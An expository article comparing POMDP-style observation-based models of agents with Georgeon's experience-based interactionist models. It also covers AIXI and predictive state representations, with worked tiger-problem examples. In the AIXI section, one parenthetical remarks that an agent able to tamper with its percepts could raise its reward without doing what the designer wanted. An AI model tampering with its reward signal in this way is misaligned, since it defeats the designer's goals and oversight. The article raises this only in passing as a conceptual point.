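# Observation-based and experience-based models of agent and environment, and what a reward on environment states assumes

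## Agents, environments and hidden state

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is everything outside it that those actions can affect. The two form a loop in which the agent acts, the environment changes, the agent receives some input, and the agent acts again. A thermostat and a room form such a loop, and so do a robot and the building it drives through.

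Researchers model this loop in two ways, which differ mainly in what they take the input to be. In an observation-based model, the input is information about the state of the environment, so a camera image counts as evidence of where the robot is. In an experience-based model, the input is only what the agent receives in response to its actions, and nothing given to the agent refers to that state. The choice of model affects what the agent has to remember, what it can learn, and how a designer can give it a goal. Most of the shared vocabulary comes from observation-based models.

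### When the agent sees everything

An environment state describes the world outside the agent in enough detail that the state and the agent's action together fix the probabilities of what happens next. In the simplest case, the agent always knows the current state. The standard model of this case is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

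T gives the probability of each possible result of an action. For example, a robot that tries to drive to the next hallway intersection may stay where it is or overshoot. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states would not change them. R also depends only on the current state and action. It is a state-based reward because it is a function of the environment's state, and a Markov reward because it does not depend on how the agent reached that state.

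Designers usually care about reward over the long run, and the common measure of that is the discounted return:

return = reward₀ + γ · reward₁ + γ² · reward₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite over an infinite run. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the expected total reward of an agent whose run ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

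A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a plain mapping from states to actions, and the best expected return V(s) that any policy can achieve from state s satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

A policy is optimal from every starting state if, in each state, it takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Such a policy depends only on the current state, so an agent in an MDP needs no memory, which is unrealistic for most robots.

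### When it doesn't

A robot may be able to tell that it is in a corridor or at a T-junction but not which corridor or junction, and it may get even the type of place wrong. *Partially Observable Environments* (Kaelbling, 1996) lists the names researchers use for this problem: incomplete perception, perceptual aliasing and hidden state. An agent that maps its latest observation to a fixed action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* (Baisero) uses a small teaching maze in which any such mapping fails to reach the goal from one of the two directions. Choosing at random reaches the goal from both directions, though inefficiently, and a fixed policy with memory also reaches it from both.

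A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose current state the agent cannot see. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), adding to the MDP a set Ω of possible observations and a function O that gives the probability of each one. In their tiger problem, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen for the tiger. Listening carries a small penalty and sometimes indicates the wrong door. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random.

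| Part | What it fixes | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | the environment states | tiger on the left; tiger on the right |
| A | the actions | open left; open right; listen |
| T(s, a, s′) | how actions change the state | listening changes nothing; opening either door re-places the tiger, 50:50 |
| R(s, a) | the reward | −1 for listening; +10 for the safe door; −100 for the tiger's door |
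| Ω | the observations | tiger heard on the left; tiger heard on the right |
| O(s′, a, o) | the chance of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | after listening, 0.85 for the correct side and 0.15 for the wrong one; after opening a door, 0.5 each |

For Kaelbling and colleagues, the designer supplies all of this, along with the discount factor and the probabilities the agent starts from. They treat the POMDP as a planning problem, in which a computer is given a complete and correct model and a reward function and works out how to behave. Murphy (2000), in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, sorts agents by whether they know the environment model and, if not, whether they learn one. An agent that learns a model can use data in place of the designer's T and O.

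T and O describe how the world behaves, and measurements can show them to be wrong, whereas R records what the designer wants. In Murphy's version, something outside the agent computes the reward, and the agent receives it as a special kind of observation. He does this because an agent that computed its own reward might reward itself by mistake, for instance if it wrongly perceived that it had reached the right place.

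### From history to belief state

The agent's history is the full sequence of its actions and inputs up to now. It includes actions because they can change parts of the state that no observation shows. Suppose an agent has listened three times and heard the tiger on the left each time. If it did nothing else, the tiger is on the left with probability above 99%. If it also opened a door after the second sound, the tiger may have moved, so the first two sounds are no longer evidence of where it is, even though the agent heard the same three sounds.

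An agent's history contains everything it can know about the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With three actions and two observations, there are six possible continuations at every step, so there are over 60 million possible histories after ten steps. Baisero notes that an agent in this problem is unlikely to encounter the same history often enough to learn from it.

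The usual way out is to boil the history down to a belief state: the probability the agent gives to each environment state, computed from its history and a model. ("Belief" is a technical term here for a list of numbers that add up to 1.) Let b(s) be the probability of state s before the agent acts. It takes action a and receives observation o. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a state s′ is

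b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The first factor is the observation function O. The second is the chance of having landed in s′, leaving the new observation aside, and to get it one adds up the ways of arriving there from each state the agent might have started in. That gives

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

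In the tiger problem, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum over T returns the old belief, and only the observation function changes it. "Left" gets 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and "right" gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing by their total of 0.5 gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The agent listens again and hears the same side. "Left" gets 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, "right" gets 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, the total is 0.745, and the belief in "left" rises to about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the two products would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

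T matters more when actions change the state. Another example from Kaelbling and colleagues has four cells in a row, with the goal in the third, and an agent that can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other cells apart. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that moves into a wall stays put. The agent starts with a third of its belief on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, its belief in those cells is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, it is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent made the same uninformative observation both times, but it can now tell that it is probably in cell 4, against the eastern wall.

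The agent needs to keep the probabilities rather than just the best guess, because the best guess is the same after one sound from the left as after two, but the sensible action is different. The expected reward of an action is the average of R over the belief state. After one sound, the belief is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two, the belief is 0.97, and the expected reward is about +6.7.

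A lecture from MIT (2025) states as a theorem that, given the belief state, future states and observations are independent of past actions and observations, so the agent can discard the past. This depends on the model being correct. If listening were correct only 65% of the time, two matching sounds would justify a belief of about 0.78. Because the update itself would not reveal the error, an agent still assuming 85% accuracy would arrive at 0.97 as before and open the door, at a true expected reward of roughly −15.

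A belief state is one kind of agent state, the general term for whatever summary of its history an agent keeps and acts on. Murphy lists several others, including the latest observation alone, a fixed window of recent observations, and the internal state of a recurrent neural network (a network that feeds part of its own output back in as input). An agent needs a model of the environment to maintain a belief state, but not to maintain any of these others.

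### Experiments and results

Baisero first shows his students the tiger problem without labels. The agent sends A3 and receives −100 and O1. It sends A1 and receives −1 and O2, then sends A1 again and gets the same. It sends A2 and receives 10 and O1. Nobody could guess from this log that there were doors or a tiger, and an agent without a model sees every problem this way. One response is to supply the missing model or have the agent learn it. In the experience-based tradition, the agent has to build everything it knows from the log itself.

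A short statement of the idea comes from the teaching material of the computer scientist Olivier Georgeon, in the IDEAL Course's *Agent and robot design according to the embodied paradigm*. The traditional designer of a simulated environment, on this account, computes the agent's input from the state:

o = f(s)

Georgeon's alternative is

result = f(experiment, s)

An experiment is an action by the agent, and its result is the input the agent receives in response. Together they make one interaction. The traditional cycle starts with observing the environment and ends with acting on it, while Georgeon's starts with an experiment and ends with its result. The same state can give different results to different experiments, and the IDEAL Course even includes environments that have no state. Its opening lesson, *Introduction to the embodied paradigm*, sums up its advice in the rule that the designer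 should not treat the agent's input data as its perception of the environment.

In this view of the tiger problem, the agent sends "listen" and gets one of two results. It has no list of states or table of hearing probabilities, so it cannot interpret a result as "the tiger is probably on the left". Two "listen" actions in a row bring the same result 74.5% of the time, but a "listen" before and a "listen" after opening a door agree only half the time. The agent could learn from its own interactions that results from before opening a door don't help predict results after it, without any notion of a tiger. The environment state s still exists inside f, and whoever wrote the simulator can look it up, but the agent never receives anything that stands for it.

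As a description of POMDPs, though, o = f(s) is too simple. The observation function of Kaelbling and colleagues depends on the action as well as the state. The tiger problem relies on this, because even with the tiger in the same place, a sound is informative after the agent listens but not after it opens a door. The two formulas are therefore closer than the course makes them look, and the difference between them can't fully explain what separates the traditions.

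### Where the two traditions come from

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework of the POMDP in 1965, and operations researchers developed it and coined the acronym. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman then presented it to artificial intelligence researchers in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), as a way to find good control strategies given a complete model of the environment. Murphy explains that control theorists call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, and speak of minimising cost instead of maximising reward. His example from control theory is a missile that has to intercept an aeroplane in the least expected time. Starting from states is natural for such a problem, because the physics of the plant is largely known and the goal depends on where things end up.

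The experience-based tradition has more scattered roots. In *Artificial Interactionism*, Guillermin and Georgeon (2022) trace it in part to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. They also cite later writers, such as William Powers, who treated an agent's input as feedback from its own action. Another source is the constructivism of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children build their knowledge of the world from sensorimotor schemes in which perceiving and acting are not yet separate. *The Radical Interactionism Conceptual Commitment* applies this idea to the design of cognitive models by replacing observation and action with a single unit, the sensorimotor interaction.

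Enactive cognitive science, named by Francisco Varela and his colleagues in 1991, is a third strand. It holds that perceiving is mastering how one's movements change one's sensations. Moving the eyes to the left, for example, makes things in view shift to the right, and seeing consists of knowing how to use such patterns. Researchers with similar sympathies disagree about how to classify the POMDP. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that artificial intelligence should take more from enactive cognitive science, yet they count the POMDP among the formal frameworks that capture some of the coupling between action and perception. Guillermin and Georgeon contrast their own model with the POMDP as it is typically used in reinforcement learning (learning to act from reward).

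The IDEAL Course argues that people build different things depending on where they take the loop between agent and environment to start, even though the loop has no beginning and the same signals pass round it either way. For a robot with a touch sensor, an observation-based designer feeds the reading into an estimate of where the robot and the obstacles are, and so needs a model of the sensor's errors and a map, or at least a set of possible maps. An experience-based designer defines "move the sensor for a set time and feel contact" as one interaction and leaves the robot to find out what tends to follow it.

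The two kinds of model differ more sharply in how a designer can specify goals. In a POMDP, a designer who wants a box in a particular room can write a reward that depends on where the box is. Guillermin and Georgeon accept that a designer who gives up control over how the agent represents its environment can no longer specify goals directly as states of the world. The designer can then only attach a fixed value, called a valence, to the interactions themselves.

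These models raise several questions. Is the experience-based model different, or can one convert it to a POMDP and back without loss? How much can an agent predict if its model has no hidden states? What happens if the reward differs between two states the agent cannot tell apart? Which goals can no reward on states express, even if the agent observes the state perfectly? If the designer assigns value to interactions instead, will the agent pursue anything in the world, or only its own inputs? Does either model better describe an agent that acts in order to perceive, or one that has to learn about its world with no prior knowledge?

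## How each model produces the agent's input, and whether one can be rewritten as the other

Suppose a robot has an arm with a touch sensor, and there may be an object in front of it. When the robot reaches forward, the sensor detects the object 90% of the time if it is there, and never reports contact if it isn't. Reaching doesn't move the object. Both kinds of model can describe this robot, and the easiest way to compare them is to follow a single reach through each.

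### One reach in each model

The POMDP has two environment states, "object" and "no object", and the agent might start with a belief of 0.5 in each. When the agent takes the action "reach", the environment moves to its next state with the probabilities in T, which here leave the state unchanged. The agent then observes "contact" or "no contact", with the probabilities in O. If it observes "no contact", its belief in "object" falls to 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 0.09. The reward for the step is R(s, a), so it can depend on whether an object was there, regardless of which observation the agent received.

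For the experience-based side, Guillermin and Georgeon define a tuple (S, I, q, v) in *Artificial Interactionism*. S is again the set of environment states. I is a set of primitive interactions, each of which refers to a small program that specifies a movement and the feedback to expect from it. "Reach and feel an object" is one such interaction, and "reach and feel nothing" is another. q(s′ | s, i) is the probability that the environment goes from state s to state s′ when the agent chooses interaction i. v(e | s, i) is the probability that the agent then receives the input e, which is also a member of I. One cycle goes like this:

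1. The agent chooses an intended interaction i, such as "reach and feel an object".
2. The robot runs the corresponding program, which moves the arm and reads the sensor.
3. The agent receives the enacted interaction e, with probability v(e | s, i). If the sensor registered contact, e is "reach and feel an object". Otherwise it is "reach and feel nothing".
4. The environment moves to its next state, with probability q(s′ | s, i).
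5. The agent compares e with i. If they match, the attempt was a success, and if they don't, it was a failure. The agent records e and chooses again.

The example of feeling for an object comes from the IDEAL Course's *Introduction to radical interactionism*. In this model, the agent's input is an interaction, which consists of an action and its result. The agent specifies the result it expects before it moves, so every choice includes a prediction.

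The agent chooses its next interaction from e and its agent state K, a data structure it builds from everything it has enacted. The sequence of enacted interactions is all the information it gets about the environment. S, q and v are part of the definition, but only the designer uses them. An agent that had them could compute the same 0.09 as the POMDP agent. Without them, after a failed reach, this agent knows only that it tried to feel an object and felt nothing.

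A later version lets one attempt return several interactions at once. *Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge* (Gay, Suro and Jamont, 2025) gives the example of an agent that intends to move and experiences both the movement and the accompanying flow of the visual scene. The attempt succeeds if the returned set includes the intended interaction. If the agent hits something, the set may contain a collision instead of a movement.

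### Inverting the cycle

The model grew out of several papers from Georgeon's group. *Enactive Cognitive Architecture* (Georgeon, 2013), a note on Georgeon's research blog, announced a paper with James Marshall and Riccardo Manzotti that introduced an "Enactive Markov Decision Process", named after the theory of enaction. *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning* (Georgeon, Wolf and Gay, 2013) describes the model's cycle in the same terms as above, with the agent trying to enact one sensorimotor scheme and finding out whether it enacted that one or another.

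In *Inverting the Interaction Cycle to Model Embodied Agents*, Georgeon and Cordier (2014) call this order, with the experiment first and its result last, an inversion of the usual cycle. The agent then has to construct perception from many such results.

In the inverted cycle, experiments and results are still two kinds of thing, whereas radical interactionism starts with interactions and treats experiments and results as abstractions that the agent may form later. *Inferring Actions and Observations from Interactions* presents an algorithm with which an agent constructs actions and observations from regularities in its stream of interactions. Gay, Mille and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous construction and exploitation of a spatial memory by a self-motivated agent*, also call their approach radical interactionism, but they begin with a set of actions and a set of results and define I as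 the set of all action-result pairs.

Guillermin and Georgeon list three differences between their tuple and the POMDP "as it is typically implemented" in reinforcement learning. Their cycle starts from the agent instead of the environment. The agent's input and output belong to the same set I, whereas a POMDP has a set of actions and a set of observations. Their tuple also has no reward defined as a function of the states.

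### Writing the tuple as a POMDP

The qualification "as it is typically implemented" matters, because the definition of a POMDP is broad enough to include the tuple. The translation only needs each part of the POMDP to have a counterpart:

| Part of the POMDP | What to put there |
|---|---|
| environment states | S |
| actions | I, as intended interactions |
| observations | I, as enacted interactions |
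| transition probabilities | q |
| observation probabilities | v |
| reward | the average valence of what the agent may enact |

The reward takes a little work. An experience-based agent collects the valence of whatever interaction it actually enacts. In state s, with intended interaction i, that valence is on average

R(s, i) = Σₑ v(e | s, i) · valence(e)

Suppose "reach and feel an object" has a valence of 5 and "reach and feel nothing" has a valence of −1. When an object is there, intending to feel it has an expected valence of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4. When nothing is there, the expected valence is −1. These two expected values are a Markov, state-based reward, although the designer never mentioned states.

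Replacing the valences with R does not change which policies are optimal. At every step, R(s, i) is the expected valence given the state and the intended interaction. Because expectation is linear, every policy has the same expected discounted total either way.

This equivalence concerns what the valences favour. It doesn't imply that an interactionist agent maximises their discounted sum, and the tuple contains no decision rule. The agents that Gay, Suro and Jamont describe use valences to make decisions, but they learn to make reliable predictions rather than to optimise the valences. A POMDP allows the same separation. For example, a planner for the tiger problem keeps its model of the world, T and O, separate from R.

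One detail does not match, because v depends on the state in which the agent acts, whereas the observation function of Kaelbling and colleagues depends on the state the action leads to. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, instead define O(a, s, o) as the probability of observing o after taking action a in state s, which, read literally, has the same form as v. To fit the tuple to Kaelbling's version, the designer can store the latest enacted interaction in the state. The new state then contains what the agent is about to receive, and the observation function only has to return it.

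One of the three differences is where the cycle starts. A run of either model is an alternating sequence of actions and inputs, so the starting point only determines whether one extra input comes before the first action. In the tiger problem, for example, the POMDP already starts from the agent, because the agent begins with a belief and acts before it hears anything.

The tuple also still fits the definition when it uses a single set, since a POMDP's actions and observations can be the same symbols. The single set lets us define success and failure, but the agent detects them by comparing two entries in its own history, so the result adds no information about the world. An ordinary POMDP agent could do the same by recording the observation it expects before each action. The IDEAL Course says that, apart from terminology, the shared set is the only formal difference between radical interactionism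 and the course's earlier model of experiments and results.

The shared set can be redundant. In their simulations, Guillermin and Georgeon reduce each interaction to one action and one outcome. If the robot's two reaching interactions work this way, they trigger the same movement and the environment responds identically to both, so in the POMDP they are two names for one action. They would be different actions only if the expected feedback changed what the robot does, for example if one program kept pushing until it detected contact and the other stopped after a fixed time.

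The absence of a state-based reward is a more substantial difference, but it limits which rewards the designer can specify and doesn't create a new kind of problem. Every assignment of valences has an equivalent state-based reward R, but some state-based rewards have no equivalent in valences, notably those that differ between states the agent cannot tell apart.

### Does an observation depend only on the state?

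Gay, Mille and colleagues avoid the word "observation" because a reader would expect an observation to depend only on the state, as in the IDEAL Course's formula o = f(s). The formula is a fair description of common practice. In one of Guillermin and Georgeon's examples, an agent learns to play an Atari game from the pixels on the screen, and the picture doesn't depend on what the agent intended when it pressed the last button.

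The POMDP's observation function depends on the action as well as the state, but either form can be rewritten as the other if the designer is free to choose the states. In the tiger problem, the designer can make the sounds depend on the state alone by adding the last action to the state. There are two places for the tiger and three possible last actions, so two states become six, and o = f(s), with some randomness in f, describes the problem exactly. The drawback is a larger and slightly odder set of states.

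The IDEAL Course's environments with no state are simpler still. If the result depends only on the action, the environment is a POMDP with a single state, and the agent always assigns that state probability 1. The agent may still have to learn which action brings which result, but its actions don't affect the results of later ones.

### Going the other way

It is less obvious that the translation works for an agent whose designer has written down no states at all. Suppose that all anyone can say about an environment is how likely each result is, given everything the agent has done and received so far and the action it takes now. Write this as Pr(result | h, a), where h is the history. A POMDP for this process always exists, and one way to build it is to let the histories themselves be the states. Taking action a in state h leads, with probability Pr(result | h, a), to the longer history that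 ends in a and that result. The observation is the last result, with certainty. If the designer has attached valences to the interactions, the reward for taking a in h is again an average:

R(h, a) = Σ Pr(result | h, a) · valence(a, result)

where the sum runs over the possible results.

A state must determine the probabilities of what happens next given the action, and a history does this because the process was defined by specifying those probabilities for each history. An agent that remembers its history knows exactly which state it is in, so nothing is hidden and the construction is an MDP.

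A POMDP that treats each history as a separate state is nearly useless as it stands, because the agent never returns to a history it has left. If a button beeps on every third press, and an agent can press it or wait at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. A model with three states, for zero, one or two presses since the last beep, predicts the beeps just as well. The guarantee that some POMDP exists is therefore of little use to a designer. The claim that a small one exists is an assumption about the environment, and it may be false. A small model can be built from hidden states, or from a list of predictions about future results.

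A designer can also start with an ordinary POMDP and write it as a tuple (S, I, q, v). Each pair of an action and an observation becomes an interaction. When the agent intends an interaction, it performs the action in it, and the enacted interaction pairs that action with the observation the agent actually receives. The only technical difficulty is that q and v give separate probabilities for the next state and for the agent's input. Suppose a robot's wheels slip 20% of the time and the robot feels itself move exactly when it moves. If the designer sets both probabilities to 0.8 and draws them independently, then in 32% of cases the robot moves without feeling it or feels a movement that never happened. The designer can fix this by putting whatever causes the slip, such as a wet patch on the floor, into the state before the robot acts, so that the movement and the feeling both depend on it.

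So each model's dynamics and inputs can be rewritten in the other's form by adding states. This rewriting preserves the reward in one direction but may not in the other.

### What the choice of model leads designers to build

Interactionists can reply, as the IDEAL Course argues, that where designers take the loop to start can lead them to design different robots, even when the two models are mathematically equivalent.

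A simulation that Guillermin and Georgeon describe shows what this means for sensors. Its agents are sharks in a basin, which can propel themselves forward, to the left or to the right but don't know at first what these actions do. One outcome, "closer", occurs when a patch of colour grows in the shark's field of view. Another, "eat", occurs when the shark moves forward and reaches food, so there is no separate action for eating. Someone who began with environment states might have added one, and supplied the distance and type of each object as input. Here the designer defined the input by the possible outcomes of a movement, and the shark has to discover that violet things are edible and solid blocks are not.

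The effect on software is more contentious. Guillermin and Georgeon criticize what they call isolated perception, in which the computation that interprets the input is independent of the computation that chooses the output. They find it even in programs that draw on Piaget's sensorimotor schemes, because many of these store triples of a perception, an action and the next perception, and so take ready-made perceptions as basic data. Their own program stores pairs of successive interactions, and then pairs of those pairs. But isolated perception is a property of the agent's software, which a POMDP does not specify. A designer can give a POMDP agent a separate perception module that estimates the state, or a single recurrent network with no part dedicated to perception. The criticism therefore applies to a habit among users of POMDPs rather than to the model itself.

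An interactionist designer can't give the agent a goal state to reach, because an agent that never receives the environment's state can't test whether it has reached one. In *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Georgeon and Sakellariou describe the aim as designing agents without building in strategies or knowledge of the environment.

The tuple doesn't enforce this restriction, however. A designer could include an interaction called "move and arrive in the north-east corner" and set v so that the agent enacts it only there. With enough interactions of this sort, the input would report the state. Even the shark's "eat" depends on the simulator checking whether the shark has entered a violet tile. In practice, the difference between the two approaches depends on the designer limiting how much the interactions in I reveal about the state.

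Determining whether the inverted cycle leads designers to build better agents, or only different ones, requires evidence from agents they have built. The shark simulation demonstrates the architecture but does not compare it with an observation-based agent. An outside review of the field in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) called the enactive redefinition of Markov decision processes a viable architecture but noted that the work had not evaluated the paradigm.

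### Separating actions from observations in time

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) do make such comparisons in *Engagement Process*, but for a different change to the loop. They object to the assumption that actions and observations take turns. A language-model agent may reason for a long time before it acts, a tool it has called may return its result much later, and a message may arrive in the meantime. In their model, time advances in small ticks. At each tick the agent may start any number of actions and receive any number of observations, including none, and the world carries on regardless.

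Observations in the Engagement Process depend only on the state, as in o = f(s), whereas radical interactionism fuses each action with its result. The state includes actions still in progress, so a tool call can affect a later observation through the state without being paired with it. An unsolicited email fits easily into this model. But in the tuple (S, I, q, v), every input is a response to an intended interaction, so the email would have to count as the result of whatever the agent was doing when it arrived, such as waiting or writing.

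Li and colleagues' Engagement Process becomes a standard POMDP if the agent takes exactly one instantaneous action and receives exactly one observation at every tick. Conversely, a POMDP can represent all the delays if its states include the pending processes. Li and colleagues do not claim that their model can express more than a POMDP. They argue that the new interface makes timing explicit where designers would otherwise tend to leave it out.

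Li and colleagues' simplest experiment shows what can happen when designers leave out the time that deliberation takes. An agent faces a task with a deadline and chooses among five modes of deliberation, from a quick guess that takes 0.2 seconds to careful thought that takes 5 seconds. They trained one agent in an environment where deliberation took time and another where it took none, then tested both in an environment where it took time. The agent trained with instant deliberation chose the slowest mode 93.6% of the time and missed 79% of its deadlines. The other chose the slowest mode 21.2% of the time and missed none. They trained each agent from a single random seed, but the gap is large and clearly comes from whether deliberation took time during training.

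In a second experiment, closer to practical use, a language model writes a long document while emails with deadlines arrive. The agent missed the deadlines for 53% of the emails when it could see new mail only between units of work. This fell to about 44% when it checked at fixed intervals, and to 31% when each email arrived as an event that could interrupt the writing. Much of the advantage follows from the design of the comparison, since the agents that missed fewer deadlines also saw new emails sooner.

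A third task, in which the agent tutors a student while several dishes cook, allows a fairer test because one rival method also received kitchen signals immediately, though it handled them with a default response written in advance. The Engagement Process kept very little of its advantage over that method, scoring 21.29 in total utility against 21.20.

These results support the general form of the interactionists' reply. A POMDP could have represented the cost of deliberation, but a designer who thinks in fixed steps can easily forget to include it, and the resulting agent behaves badly. The results don't support the particular interface that the interactionists propose, because Li and colleagues got their improvement by separating actions and observations further.

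## Models built only from actions and observations

To plan, an agent needs to know how likely each observation is if it acts in a certain way, but not what produces the observation. If its reward also depends only on its actions and observations, these probabilities determine the expected reward of every policy, so the agent can compare policies without referring to environment states. "Observation" here means any input to the agent, whatever it reveals about the world. Learning and storing the probabilities is difficult because there are so many possible histories of actions and observations.

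### Histories and percepts

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses its whole history to predict what comes next. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, describes it as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI sends an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment ν is any rule that gives the probability of each percept:

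ν(percept | history, action)

This definition is very general. The environment may react to something the agent did a million steps ago, change its behaviour without warning, or never return to an earlier condition. The designer doesn't write a reward on states, because the reward arrives as a number inside the percept. (An agent that can tamper with its percepts may therefore be able to raise its reward without doing what the designer wanted.)

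The drawback is that no history ever recurs, so the agent can't learn by keeping separate statistics for each one. AIXI instead learns which environment it is in. It treats every computable environment ν as a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. After every percept, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that percept.

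Suppose an agent has pressed a button nine times and heard a beep on the third, sixth and ninth press. It considers only two hypotheses, that the button beeps on every third press and that it beeps at random with probability 1/3 on each press. If the program for the random button is two bits shorter, that hypothesis starts with four times the weight. The regular button produces these nine results with probability 1, and the random button produces them with probability (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.003. After nine presses, the regular button has 98.7% of the combined weight. The agent has learned this without seeing any history twice, because each hypothesis applies to every history.

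AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over its hypotheses and possible future percepts. Nobody can run AIXI exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Aslanides built approximations that use a short list of hypotheses and sample possible futures instead of examining them all. He tested them in a 10 × 10 maze in which one tile dispenses a reward 75% of the time.

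One of his agents assumed that the maze had a single dispenser and only had to work out where it was. Another modelled each tile separately, without that assumption, and earned less reward, partly because it kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser. Planning also took a lot of computation. Even an agent that knew the true environment failed to find the dispenser when it sampled too few futures.

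AIXI has theoretical faults too. Aslanides cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI doesn't explore enough to be optimal in the long run, and a result by Jan Leike and Hutter that it can perform poorly with some starting weights. Because AIXI assumes so little about the environment, it depends heavily on those weights.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

An agent could discard most of its history if it kept what that history implied about the future. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) propose that the agent keep a list of predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear the tiger on the left, listen, hear it on the left again". It succeeds if the agent takes the actions and receives the observations in that order. Each prediction, p(t | h), is the probability that test t succeeds after history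 h, given that the agent takes the test's actions.

There are infinitely many tests, but the predictions for a few of them may determine all the rest. A predictive state representation, or PSR, uses such a set of predictions as its state. In a linear PSR, the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions in this set. The tests in a smallest sufficient set are called core tests.

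The tiger problem has two hidden states, so it makes a convenient example. The probabilities that a test succeeds from each hidden state form the test's outcome vector. The table gives the outcome vectors of four tests and shows how to build each one from the first two:

| Test | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Weight on "hear left" | Weight on "hear right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| listen, hear left | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
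| listen, hear right | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| listen, hear left, listen, hear left | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.8725 | −0.1275 |
| listen, hear left, listen, hear right | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

Neither of the first two outcome vectors is a multiple of the other, so any pair of numbers is a weighted sum of them. This is why "listen, hear left" and "listen, hear right" can serve as the core tests. The weights are the same for both hidden states, so they also hold when the agent is unsure which state it is in. The agent can use them after any history without knowing anything about the tiger.

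Let x be the current prediction for "hear left" and y the current prediction for "hear right". Both start at 0.5. If the agent listens and hears the left side, the new value of x is the probability of hearing left twice divided by the probability of hearing it once:

x′ = (0.8725x − 0.1275y) / x = 0.3725 / 0.5 = 0.745

In the same way, the new value of y is 0.1275(x + y) / x, or 0.255. If the agent hears a sound from the left again, x rises to about 0.829. An agent with a belief state would now be 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, which implies the same 0.829 probability that the next sound comes from the left. Opening a door returns both predictions to 0.5. The PSR predicts every sound exactly as well as the POMDP does, and its state consists only of predictions about sounds.

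For any core test q, action a and observation o, the update is

p(q | h, a, o) = p(a, o, q | h) / p(a, o | h)

The numerator is the prediction for a longer test, which starts with a and o and continues with q. The numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of the core predictions, so the agent only needs to store the weights.

Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR never needs more core tests than the smallest POMDP of the same environment has hidden states. With n hidden states, every outcome vector is a list of n numbers, and at most n such lists can be linearly independent (meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others). Their algorithm for finding the core tests starts with the empty test and repeatedly adds one action and one observation to the front of the tests it has. It keeps each new test whose outcome vector is linearly independent of the vectors of the tests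 it has already kept. It stops when it can find no more, and no test it keeps is longer than n steps.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) derives the same model without starting from a POMDP. It uses an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test, and p(t | h) as each entry. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, equals the number of core tests. If a POMDP with k hidden states describes the environment, every row is a mixture of k rows, one for each hidden state, so the rank can't exceed k.

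### How much smaller a PSR can be

A PSR sometimes needs fewer core tests than the POMDP has states. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, describe an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. The POMDP has ten states because the agent may be loaded or unloaded in each cell. Carrying a load doesn't affect anything the agent can observe, so the PSR doesn't represent the load and has only five core tests.

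In other cases, a linear PSR is no smaller than a model with hidden states. Littman and colleagues give the example of five states in a row. "Float" moves the agent one step left or right at random, and "reset" takes it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when it is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats, the probability that a reset produces a 1 is 0.5. After three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. An agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent interactions can't track this probability exactly, because once it remembers only floats, it can't tell how many came before them. A linear PSR can, but it needs five core tests, as many as there are hidden states.

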